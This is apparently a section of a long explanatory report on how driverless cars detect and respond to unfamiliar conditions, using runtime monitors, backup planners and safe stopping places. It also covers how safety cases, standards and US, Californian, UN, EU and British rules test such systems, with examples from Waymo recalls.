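A system therefore needs several kinds of monitor. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring sensor data, the surrounding context, the flow of data, and the model's outputs and response time. It also recommends checking over different time spans, because a warehouse's lights can fail in an instant, whereas growing crops change a farm robot's surroundings over weeks. A driving system needs this too, because glare can blind a camera in a second and dirt can build up on its lens over days.

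### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that is right almost every time can still produce mostly false alarms if novel scenes are rare. Suppose that 1 scene in 100,000 is novel, and that a detector catches 99% of novel scenes and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of familiar ones. In 10 million scenes, 100 are novel and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, or roughly 100 for each true one. The probability that an alarm is true is

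0.99 × 0.00001 / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 1%

To make half the alarms true, engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

If a detector raises a false alarm in about one of every 1,000 scenes and each scene lasts ten seconds, each car has a false alarm about every three hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day passes through 3.6 million scenes a day, of which 36 are novel, and has about 3,600 false alarms. If every alarm leads to a one-minute remote request, staff spend 60 hours a day on false alarms and about 36 minutes on true ones. If every alarm instead leads to a 30-second stop, the cars are stopped needlessly for a combined 30 hours a day, and each stop in moving traffic risks a rear-end collision.

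The number of false alarms depends on how often the detector checks for unfamiliar conditions. If it checked ten times a second, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it would raise one every 100 seconds on average. Engineers can require several alarms in a short period before the car responds. This filters out brief glitches, but successive camera frames are nearly identical, so a mistake in one often recurs in the next. The requirement also delays the car's response. At 100 km/h, a car travels 14 metres during a half-second delay.

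The calibrated vision-language monitors are much further from practical use than the detector in the example. If only 1 path in 100,000 were unsafe, the monitors would raise more than 50,000 false alarms for each true one at their measured rates. This estimate is probably too high, because the rates come from deliberately difficult scenarios and ordinary roads may cause fewer false alarms.

A 1% chance that a scene is novel is 1,000 times the usual chance. It may justify slowing down slightly, which adds a few seconds to the trip, but not an emergency stop on a freeway. The car should therefore choose its response based on both the probability of danger and the harm the response could cause.

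### Slowing and backup planners

The mildest response is to drive more cautiously. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) describes a planner whose safety constraint accounts for uncertainty in its perception. The paper reports that, of the methods it compared, only this one produced safe motion in out-of-distribution scenarios without extra training, and that it was not overly cautious in familiar ones. Slowing gives the sensors more time and shortens braking distance. But a car driving much more slowly than surrounding traffic is itself a hazard, and slowing is not enough if the road ahead is impassable.

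A stronger response is to transfer control to a simpler planner. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for end-to-end driving models. It forecasts the movements of the car and nearby vehicles over the next three seconds and checks whether they will collide. Because forecasts become less reliable further ahead, it gradually enlarges the outlines of the other vehicles, up to double their size. Once the number of recent alarms passes a threshold, a rule-based planner takes over, plots a path around obstacles and follows traffic at a safe distance. The learned model regains control only after several of its proposed paths in a row pass the check.

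Wang and colleagues report that ARGUS prevented 64% of violations in simulation and raised driving scores by an average of 150%. The score increase is large partly because some of the models were weak to begin with. Two of the three tested, TCP and UniAD, also had the lowest success rates in Fail2Drive. A backup planner that uses the same camera data as the learned model can miss the same obstacles.

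### How Mosaic chooses between planners

Mosaic, the combined planner from the interPlan comparison, runs the partly learned FlowDrive\* and the rule-based PDM-Closed all the time instead of waiting for an alarm. A shared verifier rejects any proposed path that it expects to cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, assuming that other road users keep their present speed and direction. Mosaic then scores the remaining paths:

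S = S_coll × S_driv × S_dir × G × (5 S_prog + 7 S_ttc + 2 S_comf) / 14

Every term lies between 0 and 1. The first three cover collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction. They multiply the rest, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. The terms in brackets cover progress, time to collision and comfort. G penalises standing still. It is 1 if the car covers at least a fifth of the distance expected at its current speed, and decreases proportionally below that.

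Suppose a slow vehicle is ahead, and all three safety terms are 1 for every path. The other values below are invented.

| Proposed path | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Follow slowly | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Wait behind it | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

If one planner proposes overtaking and the other proposes following slowly, Mosaic follows, but it overtakes if the only alternative is waiting. This preference for progress could be a disadvantage at a fully blocked road, where waiting is correct, although the verifier should still reject a path into a detected obstacle.

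If both proposals fail verification, Mosaic brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared, about twice the deceleration that the original planners used in an emergency. On nuPlan's Val14 test, the two planners failed verification in 0.45% and 0.37% of time steps, and both failed in 0.12%. If they failed independently, both would fail in only about 0.0017% of steps. The actual joint rate is some 70 times higher, so each planner is much more likely than usual to fail when the other has failed and a backup is needed.

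Mosaic's safety gain came from its verifier rather than from choosing between its two planners, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\*. Each original planner caused 25 at-fault collisions in the 1,118 scenarios. With the stricter shared verifier, PDM-Closed alone caused 17, FlowDrive\* alone caused 15, and Mosaic caused 16. Without the verifier, Mosaic caused 40. Choosing between the planners improved progress and reduced the number of scenarios scoring zero to 17, compared with 28 and 23 when each planner ran alone with the verifier.

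The verifier's two-second horizon limits the car's safe speed. An obstacle two seconds ahead of a car travelling at v metres per second is 2v metres away, and braking at a deceleration a takes v²/2a metres. The car can therefore stop in time only if v is at most 4a. If a is 8 m/s², the limit is 115 km/h, but if a wet road halves the available braking, the limit falls to 58 km/h. This calculation ignores any delay before the brakes act.

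Inaccurate forecasts also limit the verifier. For example, a forecast that assumes constant speed and direction predicts that every car in a roundabout will drive straight. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) measured the effect in simulation. On the curved lanes, constant-velocity forecasts missed 29% of dangerous actions and flagged 13% of safe ones as dangerous, while a learned model missed 7.5% and wrongly flagged 1.1%. A learned model could make a verifier more accurate in traffic like its training data, but it would also reintroduce brittleness in unfamiliar traffic. Le Large and colleagues attribute four of Mosaic's 16 remaining collisions to constant-velocity forecasts and noisy perception.

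### Remote assistance and safe stopping places

*Shifts* (2021), which introduced a dataset for studying distribution shift, suggests that a car could ask a remote operator for help when its model is uncertain. An operator may recognise an odd situation immediately, but an answer that takes 20 seconds cannot prevent a collision two seconds away, so the car must first reach a state in which it can wait safely. It also needs a plan for answers that are slow, as in the San Francisco blackout, or wrong, as when an agent told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

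If the car cannot continue, it needs to reach a minimal risk condition. Emergency braking in the current lane may avoid an immediate crash, but it can leave the car stopped somewhere dangerous, such as on a level crossing, in rising water, just beyond a bend on a freeway or across the exit of a fire station.

The best choice depends on what the car can still do. In a hypothetical case, a car on a freeway has a partly blocked sensor, and the shoulder is 500 metres ahead. Suppose that stopping in its lane carries a 0.1% chance per minute of being hit, or about 1% over a ten-minute wait for help. If driving slowly to the shoulder carries a 0.05% risk of a crash and waiting there adds 0.1%, continuing is nearly seven times safer. If the car has lost all its forward sensors and the risk of driving on is 5%, it should stop where it is.

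Designers need a ranked set of stopping places, such as a parking area, a side street, a shoulder and finally the current lane. While the car is working normally, it can keep updating a path to the best place within reach, so it does not have to find one after a sensor fails. Following this path should depend on as few components as possible, with separate power for the brakes and steering. The car also has to warn other drivers, let passengers out safely and give emergency crews a way to move it. For a fleet, designers must check that hundreds of cars will not choose the same few places at once.

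If a car stays nearly stationary when it is not at a stop sign or red light, ARGUS treats it as in danger, and its backup planner tries to get it moving. This could clear a robotaxi from an intersection, but a car waiting behind a fallen tree might be right to stay still. Software that relies only on the duration of a stop cannot distinguish the two cases.

### What a monitor has to watch

A planner may ignore an obstacle that the car has detected, as TransFuser++ did on a blocked road in Fail2Drive, so detection alone does not make a car safe. A monitor that checked only perception would have missed this mistake. Checking the planned path against the detected objects could have caught it, and Mosaic's verifier does this kind of check.

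Gerstenecker and colleagues found that models in unfamiliar scenes usually defaulted to following the lane instead of stopping or waiting. An alarm that detected unfamiliar scenes would not have changed this by itself, because the models had not learned a suitable fallback. Developers have to supply one and test that it works in the scenes that trigger the alarm.

A collision-free path can also be wrong. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested faults that affected a whole trip, such as skipping a required checkpoint. A monitor that predicted only immediate driving risks detected none of these faults, and 48% of trips succeeded with it, compared with 44% without a monitor. A monitor of the trip's current state detected 41% of the faults but left the success rate at 44%, presumably because many of its alarms came too late. A car that drives smoothly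 into a coned-off freeway lane could likewise pass a collision check until it reaches the workers.

### Training for rare scenes instead

Developers can also try to make fewer scenes unfamiliar by collecting more driving data, which helps most with situations that are only moderately rare. If a kind of scene occurs once in 100 million, the chance that a dataset of N scenes contains no example is about e^(−N/100,000,000), which is 37% for 100 million scenes and 0.7% for 500 million. But if the scene occurs once in 10 billion, a dataset of 500 million still has a 95% chance of missing it. Even when the dataset does include an example, one is rarely enough to learn from. More data also doesn't always prepare a model for new conditions. Motion predictors trained on the larger Waymo dataset mostly transferred worse than those trained on Argoverse 2.

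Synthetic scenes let developers choose how often a rare event appears. The measured gains so far are modest. After retraining on bent roads, LaneGCN still predicted paths that left the road in nearly half of the worst-case scenes, and training against disruptive simulated vehicles raised Plan-R1's score by only about five points on the smaller interPlan set. Both tests resembled the training scenes, so they give little evidence about hazards the developers did not imagine. Filos and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every driving situation by generating random variations in a simulator.

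CaRL, a planner trained with reinforcement learning, has the best published result in new cities, where it clearly outscored the rule-based and imitation planners. Canevaro and colleagues note that this training requires a lot of computation and a carefully designed reward. Their test also left out perception, so CaRL's score does not show that it could recognise an unfamiliar object through a camera.

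Some developers hope that vision-language models can reason about unfamiliar scenes using general knowledge from text and images. The evidence is mixed. Letting a language model choose manoeuvres for PDM-Closed raised or lowered its interPlan score, depending on which language model was used. SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model, collided in 87% of the Fail2Drive scenarios with pedestrians walking in the lane. Its text output often described following a car or cyclist that did not exist. Qwen's own answers caught fewer than 5% of SimLingo's unsafe paths, but a simple classifier found much more useful information in Qwen's internal activity, so the model had encoded signs of danger that its answers did not reflect. Neither result covers the largest current models, which may do better but also need to answer quickly enough to help a moving car.

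A car still needs a monitor after its planner is better trained, but a larger share of the monitor's alarms will be false because novel scenes are rarer. If new data reduced novel scenes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the detector in the earlier example would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each true one instead of 100. The car would be safer overall, but remote staff would see almost nothing but false alarms and might start to dismiss the real ones. Developers who improve a planner therefore have to reduce its monitor's false-alarm rate too, or reserve the most disruptive responses for stronger evidence of danger.

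## Safety cases, standards and permits

Monitors, backup planners and safe stopping places reduce the risk from unfamiliar conditions, but someone still has to decide whether a car that has them is safe enough to carry passengers. Developers increasingly address this question with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. California requires one under rules it adopted in April 2026, and new United Nations rules take the same approach.

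### A safety case for one claim

Nobody could prove that a robotaxi never enters closed freeway lanes, since one entry in a billion miles would make the claim false. A usable claim sets a limit, for example that the car wrongly enters fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the closed lanes it encounters. It also has to define a closed lane, because a definition that covers only roadworks leaves out lanes closed by a crash or a police traffic break. And it needs an exception for a car that an officer waves into a coned-off lane.

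The claim rests on several narrower ones. For each, the developer should gather evidence and state in advance what observation would defeat it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Closure data: the car knows of planned closures before it reaches them | Comparison of the car's map with road agencies' work records | A crew is at work in a lane that the map shows as open |
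| Recognition: the car recognises closures that are missing from its map | Recorded, simulated and staged closures, by day, at night and in rain | The car drives between cones while its logs show an open lane |
| Priority: the car stays out of a lane it has recognised as closed | Closed-loop tests with merging trucks and other hazards nearby | The logs show that the car recognised the closure and entered anyway |
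| Coverage: the tests represent the closures that cars meet | A log of encountered closures, sorted by kind | Cars keep meeting kinds of closure that no test contains |
| Stability: new software keeps all these properties | The same tests, repeated on every release | A release fails where the previous one passed |

A single entry into a closed lane does not necessarily disprove the main claim, because the claim allows a small rate of entries. Waymo's 11 recorded entries in October and November 2026 would be within the limit only if its cars had met more than 110,000 closed lanes in those months. But engineers should be able to trace every entry to the sub-claim that failed, which outsiders cannot do from the public filings.

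Brittleness enters mainly through coverage. Let c be the share of encounters that belong to a tested kind, f the rate of wrongful entries there, and g the rate for untested kinds. The overall rate is

r = c × f + (1 − c) × g

Suppose the tests cover the kinds of closure that make up 99% of encounters, and the car fails in 1 of every 100,000 of those encounters and 1 of every 10 of the rest. The overall failure rate is then about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from untested kinds. Eliminating every failure on the tested kinds would still leave the rate at 1 in 1,000. To meet the limit, the developer would have to reduce the untested share of encounters from 1% to about 0.09%, assuming the car still fails in 1 of every 10 of them.

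A developer can estimate the unseen share from its own logs with the standard Good–Turing estimate. The chance that the next encounter is of a kind never seen before is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters. If 5,000 logged closures include 20 kinds that occurred only once, the chance is 0.4%. Even if the developer has tested every kind in its logs, this chance is more than four times what the example allows.

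The estimate assumes that future roads will resemble past ones and that encounters are independent. It also depends on how people categorise closures, and a learned model may group them differently. In Fail2Drive, for example, PlanT 2.0 could handle a roadworks scene only when the cones were present. An engineer could easily have put the scenes with and without cones in the same category and considered both tested. Closures that the software failed to recognise may also be missing from the log.

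### What the standards ask

Four documents guide most of this work. All are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. An example is a car that drives between traffic cones while every component works as designed. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor. Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, such as a faded sign or oddly spaced cones, that expose a weakness in the design. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios safer and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also keep watching for new hazards once the cars are in use.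 The standard does not specify how much searching is enough, which is the hardest question for a learned model.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous product. The safety expert Philip Koopman was its principal author. It lists subjects that a safety case has to address, including training data and what the car does when it leaves its ODD, and it calls for independent assessment. It sets no minimum driving score and prescribes no technology. Its method for field feedback suits rare conditions well. Developers attach measurements called safety performance indicators to the claims in the argument. In the freeway example, one indicator would be the share of encountered closures that cars wrongly enter. If it rises above 1 in 10,000, part of the argument needs correcting, even if nobody has been hurt.

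ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two ISO standards to AI components in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional ISO document that committees can publish faster than a full standard. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for the AI component from the needs of the whole vehicle, manage datasets as carefully as software, and build an assurance argument that covers the component's performance after deployment. For the freeway car, engineers would turn "recognise closures" into requirements on distance, lighting and layout, and would have to show that the data include enough examples of each.

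The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) gives the most detailed steps for a single learned component. Its six stages cover the scope of the assurance, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each stage produces part of the safety argument. Developers have to justify that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The verification data must stay separate from the development data, and people outside the development team should assemble them, to guard against tuning the model to its own test. But if both teams think of the same kinds of road closure, the verification data will still miss the other kinds.

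Some people distrust safety cases, with good reason. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers involved, partly because those responsible assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years was already safe. A robotaxi company with a low crash rate could easily make the same assumption. The engineer Nancy Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) argues more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is.

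Supporters reply that these are faults of bad safety cases. Haddon-Cave himself wanted shorter ones, written by people who know the system, and suggested calling them "risk cases". Stating in advance what observation would defeat a claim also helps against Leveson's objection, as does having an assessor whose job is to look for that observation. Neither measure works if the company can choose a friendly assessor or quietly rewrite the claim after a failure.

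### Waymo's published framework

Waymo has published more about its method than most developers. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Waymo's Favarò and colleagues set the overall goal as the absence of unreasonable risk. They sort hazards by whether they arise from the car's architecture, its driving behaviour or its daily operation, such as when a passenger leaves a door open. Each category needs its own acceptance criteria, and a separate review examines how credible the evidence is. Waymo's 2025 paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* describes criteria for approving a new software release.

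Outsiders can check whether this framework is coherent and compare it with UL 4600. They can also compare Waymo's crash counts with the reports it must file. Its recall filings show that internal committees restricted service and decided on recalls. But the papers describe a method and do not give the full argument or test results for a particular release. Outsiders therefore cannot find out which closures Waymo tested before it returned to freeways in June 2026, what score counted as a pass, or whether engineers had doubts about coverage.

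The legal scholar Smith wants Waymo to be much more forthcoming after incidents by explaining what happened and why, admitting what it does not yet know, and stating when it has put each fix in place. He also praises its academic work and suggests that its researchers speak directly with the public. Disclosing more would cost little compared with a test programme, though a company facing lawsuits may have legal reasons to say less.

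### US recalls

US federal law does not require approval before an automated driving system goes into service. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights, not driving decisions. NHTSA has long encouraged developers to publish safety self-assessments, but these are voluntary and NHTSA does not approve or comment on them, according to *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington. The assessments tend to be high-level descriptions.

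Federal control therefore mostly begins after something has gone wrong. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and repair it free of charge. The manufacturer describes the defect and proposes the remedy itself. According to the NHTSA filing for the June freeway recall, Waymo also identified the affected vehicles from its own software records. Only Waymo had this information because it owns all the cars.

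NHTSA's letter on the flood recall shows how little the agency has to approve. NHTSA wrote it before Waymo had a final remedy, and reminded the company that it must file eight quarterly status reports, followed by three annual ones. These reports mainly track how many vehicles have been repaired, which is useful when owners have to bring their cars to a dealer, but less so when a robotaxi company can update its whole fleet in days. When Waymo filed the school-bus recall in December 2025, every affected car already had the new software, according to its report to NHTSA, but a 100% completion rate is not evidence that a repair works.

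NHTSA does have stronger powers. It can investigate, order a recall, and require a better remedy if the first proves inadequate, but it uses these powers slowly. It announced its review of the school-bus repair on 9 November 2026, The Straits Times reports, almost a year after Waymo had finished installing the software. A recall can make a company admit a fault publicly, but it doesn't require the company to prove that the repair works before the cars return to the same roads.

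### California's rules of April 2026

California's DMV can act before a failure. Under the rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to carry the public. Cars and other light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles at each stage, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

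These distances are a weak test of rare conditions. By the rule of three, 100,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only rates above 30 per million miles, about eight times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. A condition that occurs in one mile in 10,000 would occur in about ten of those miles, so the evidence about unfamiliar situations has to come from the safety case.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires applicants to submit a "comprehensive description" of their safety case, including the evidence on functional safety, the safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. The safety case must follow "relevant standards and best practices", but the article names none for these subjects. The DMV may consult outside experts and ask for more information. Applicants must also list conditions in which the car cannot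 drive reliably and explain how it reacts to them. The conditions the rules suggest include fog, wet roads and construction zones.

According to Covington, industry commenters objected that the requirement goes further than UL 4600's definition of a safety case, but the DMV rejected the objection. Some also worried that outside reviewers would see confidential material, and the DMV replied that contracts would protect it. In Covington's own reading, a different weakness is that the rules let the DMV refuse a permit over an "unreasonable risk" without defining the term. The department can therefore respond to hazards nobody listed, but a company cannot know in advance how good its closure tests have to be.

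The rules also leave a gap for learned models. A company must submit an updated safety case and drive more test miles before it makes any of seven changes, such as adding a new type of road, a new area or a vehicle model, or raising the top speed by more than 15 mph, but a new software release is not one of them. The August 2025 release that made some Waymo cars drive past school buses changed how the software predicted other road users, so a similar update would apparently not trigger a review. Requiring a review for every release might delay urgent repairs. The DMV could instead require one when a company retrains or replaces a component that the safety case depends on.

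The DMV can now respond to a fault with a limit that fits it, such as reducing the fleet, excluding certain roads, hours or weather, or requiring a test driver in each car. Its November 2026 freeway order against Waymo, for example, did not affect service on surface streets. The rules would have allowed a much broader response, because an open federal recall of the driving software is grounds for immediate suspension of the vehicles it covers, and Waymo's second freeway recall appears to cover its whole driverless fleet. The DMV's discretion matters because automatic suspension would discourage companies from reporting defects early.

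To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift it once satisfied. This is stronger than the federal process because the company stays off the restricted road until the DMV accepts the evidence. But the article does not require independent tests, and in Waymo's case the DMV has said only which abilities the cars must demonstrate.

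The rules may not last in this form. Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a union, have vowed legal action and that state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules. Some equipment requirements might also conflict with NHTSA's authority over vehicle design.

### UN, European and British rules

Most countries outside North America rely on type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a regulation for type approval under a 1958 agreement, and the other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United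 States can turn into national rules without adopting type approval.

The type-approval regulation, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the draft will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported in June that the framework would take effect in about a month.

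The rules require an audited safety management system, credible test tools, monitoring after deployment, and performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the parallel technical regulation, which combines a safety case with virtual, track and road tests. Neither text relies on a single pass mark. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, described the draft as a framework for evidence rather than one "bright-line performance metric". Developers therefore have no fixed test to train for, but the result depends on how hard each authority questions the evidence. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as a beginning but cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

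The European Union has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. An approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, reviews its documents and has the vehicle tested. The manufacturer must then report safety-relevant events in service. The regulation originally covered only small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. Approval does not by itself allow a robotaxi service, because member states still decide where and how these vehicles may operate. The EU's AI Act leaves requirements for learned components in vehicles mostly to this type-approval law.

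Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of the system still depends on secondary legislation. The government has planned full implementation for the second half of 2027, with smaller commercial pilots possible from 2026. The Act bases its standard on "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and withholding safety information from the authorities can be a crime. The Act also provides for independent inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. They could look for causes such as poor coverage, which need not appear in a traffic citation or recall filing.

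| System | Check before public service | Power after a failure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | None for driving ability | Recall, investigation, order for a better remedy | In force |
| California | Test miles, safety case, permit | Targeted limits, suspension, revocation | Adopted in April 2026, partly phased in |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Audit, safety case, tests, type approval | Approval authorities act nationally | Draft, in force around 30 January 2027 at the earliest |
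| EU | Audit, tests, type approval | Corrective measures, withdrawal of approval | In force since 2022 |
| Britain | Authorisation of the vehicle, licence for the operator | Changes to or suspension of the authorisation, fines | Law passed, full system planned for 2027 |

### How a company could prove a repair

None of these systems yet sets a general standard of proof for a repair, but several proposals from standards, critics and city officials could help provide one.

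The cheapest option is to repeat a fixed set of regression tests on every software release. UL 4600 already calls for developers to reassess their safety case when the product changes. For closed lanes, 30,000 simulated encounters of 30 seconds each amount to 250 hours of driving, which 100 computers running the simulation in real time could finish in two and a half hours. Building and maintaining realistic scenes costs far more than running them. Passing all 30,000 would be much weaker evidence than passing 30,000 real encounters, because many simulated scenes are variations on the same few closures. Regression tests are best at catching old faults that return, and they would not reveal faults in handling closures missing from the test set.

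Scenarios chosen by someone else address that weakness. AMLAS calls for separate verification data, and Fail2Drive bars developers from training on its routes. A regulator could go further and have road crews stage closures that the company has not seen. Each closure needs a closed road or test track, workers and equipment, and becomes less useful once the company has seen it. The sample would also be small. If a car stayed out of all 60 staged closures, the regulator could conclude from the rule of three only that its failure rate is probably below 5%. The tests would still reveal, before the car meets a real crew, a repair that fails on ordinary cones.

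A staged return to service provides more encounters. Koopman suggested putting safety drivers in Waymo's cars during school hours, and California can now impose a similar condition. If 50 cars with safety drivers each met four freeway closures a night, they would reach 3,000 encounters in 15 nights. That would be enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 if the cars made no mistakes. At an assumed $40 an hour for eight-hour shifts, the safety drivers would cost $240,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 150 nights and cost $2.4 million.

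Those figures hold only if all encounters are independent. If the 200 encounters each night involve only 20 different closures, a cautious analyst would count 20 a night, and the smaller target would take 150 nights. A bad repair can also look good if the specialist takes over before the car can make a mistake, so the company has to count every such takeover and replay it in simulation to see what the car would have done.

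Public exposure data would let others check such results. Teoh and colleagues have called for standardised mileage reports, and San Francisco has called for records of stopped cars. California's new rules partly meet these requests by requiring reports on mileage, collisions, hard braking, immobilised vehicles and system failures. The system failure reports replaced reports of disengagements, the occasions when the automated system is switched off or gives up control. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that stakeholders wanted to avoid large numbers of reports about routine deactivations unrelated to safety.

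The change makes sense, but engineers usually take "system failure" to mean a malfunction. A car that enters a closed lane with every component working might not count as a system failure, although it could appear in the separate reports of traffic violations. The required measures also don't include the number of closures that cars encountered. Counting them would take engineering work and an independent record of closures, and companies may object that the data reveal where and how they operate. Publishing monthly totals for each city and software release would protect most of that information and still let outsiders calculate a failure rate.

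A repair that works in one car can fail when hundreds need help at once, so proving that a fleet can handle a citywide emergency requires a different kind of evidence. In late 2024 a federal transport advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies". Smith, who highlights that advice, and Matthew Wansley want the planning to cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by the cars. San Francisco has asked for joint exercises.

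California now sets measurable requirements for part of this. Since July 2026, companies applying for a permit have had to certify that staff will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one call lasted 53 minutes. When an electronic message closes an area, a company also has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The streets may not be clear by then, because a car stuck behind other traffic may take much longer to leave, and one without a mobile connection may never receive the instruction. Applicants must also certify that they have a redundant communications network, but a certificate does not show how the network performs when a whole district loses power.

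A drill could show this at fairly low cost. On a quiet night, a company can send its remote staff five times the usual number of simulated requests, without stopping any cars, and measure how much waiting times grow. It can then cut one mobile network for a small group of cars on a closed site and see where they stop. A full exercise with fire crews and blocked streets would be much more expensive, and the city would pay part of the cost. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin already subsidise the development of these cars, which is a good reason for the companies to pay for the crews' time.
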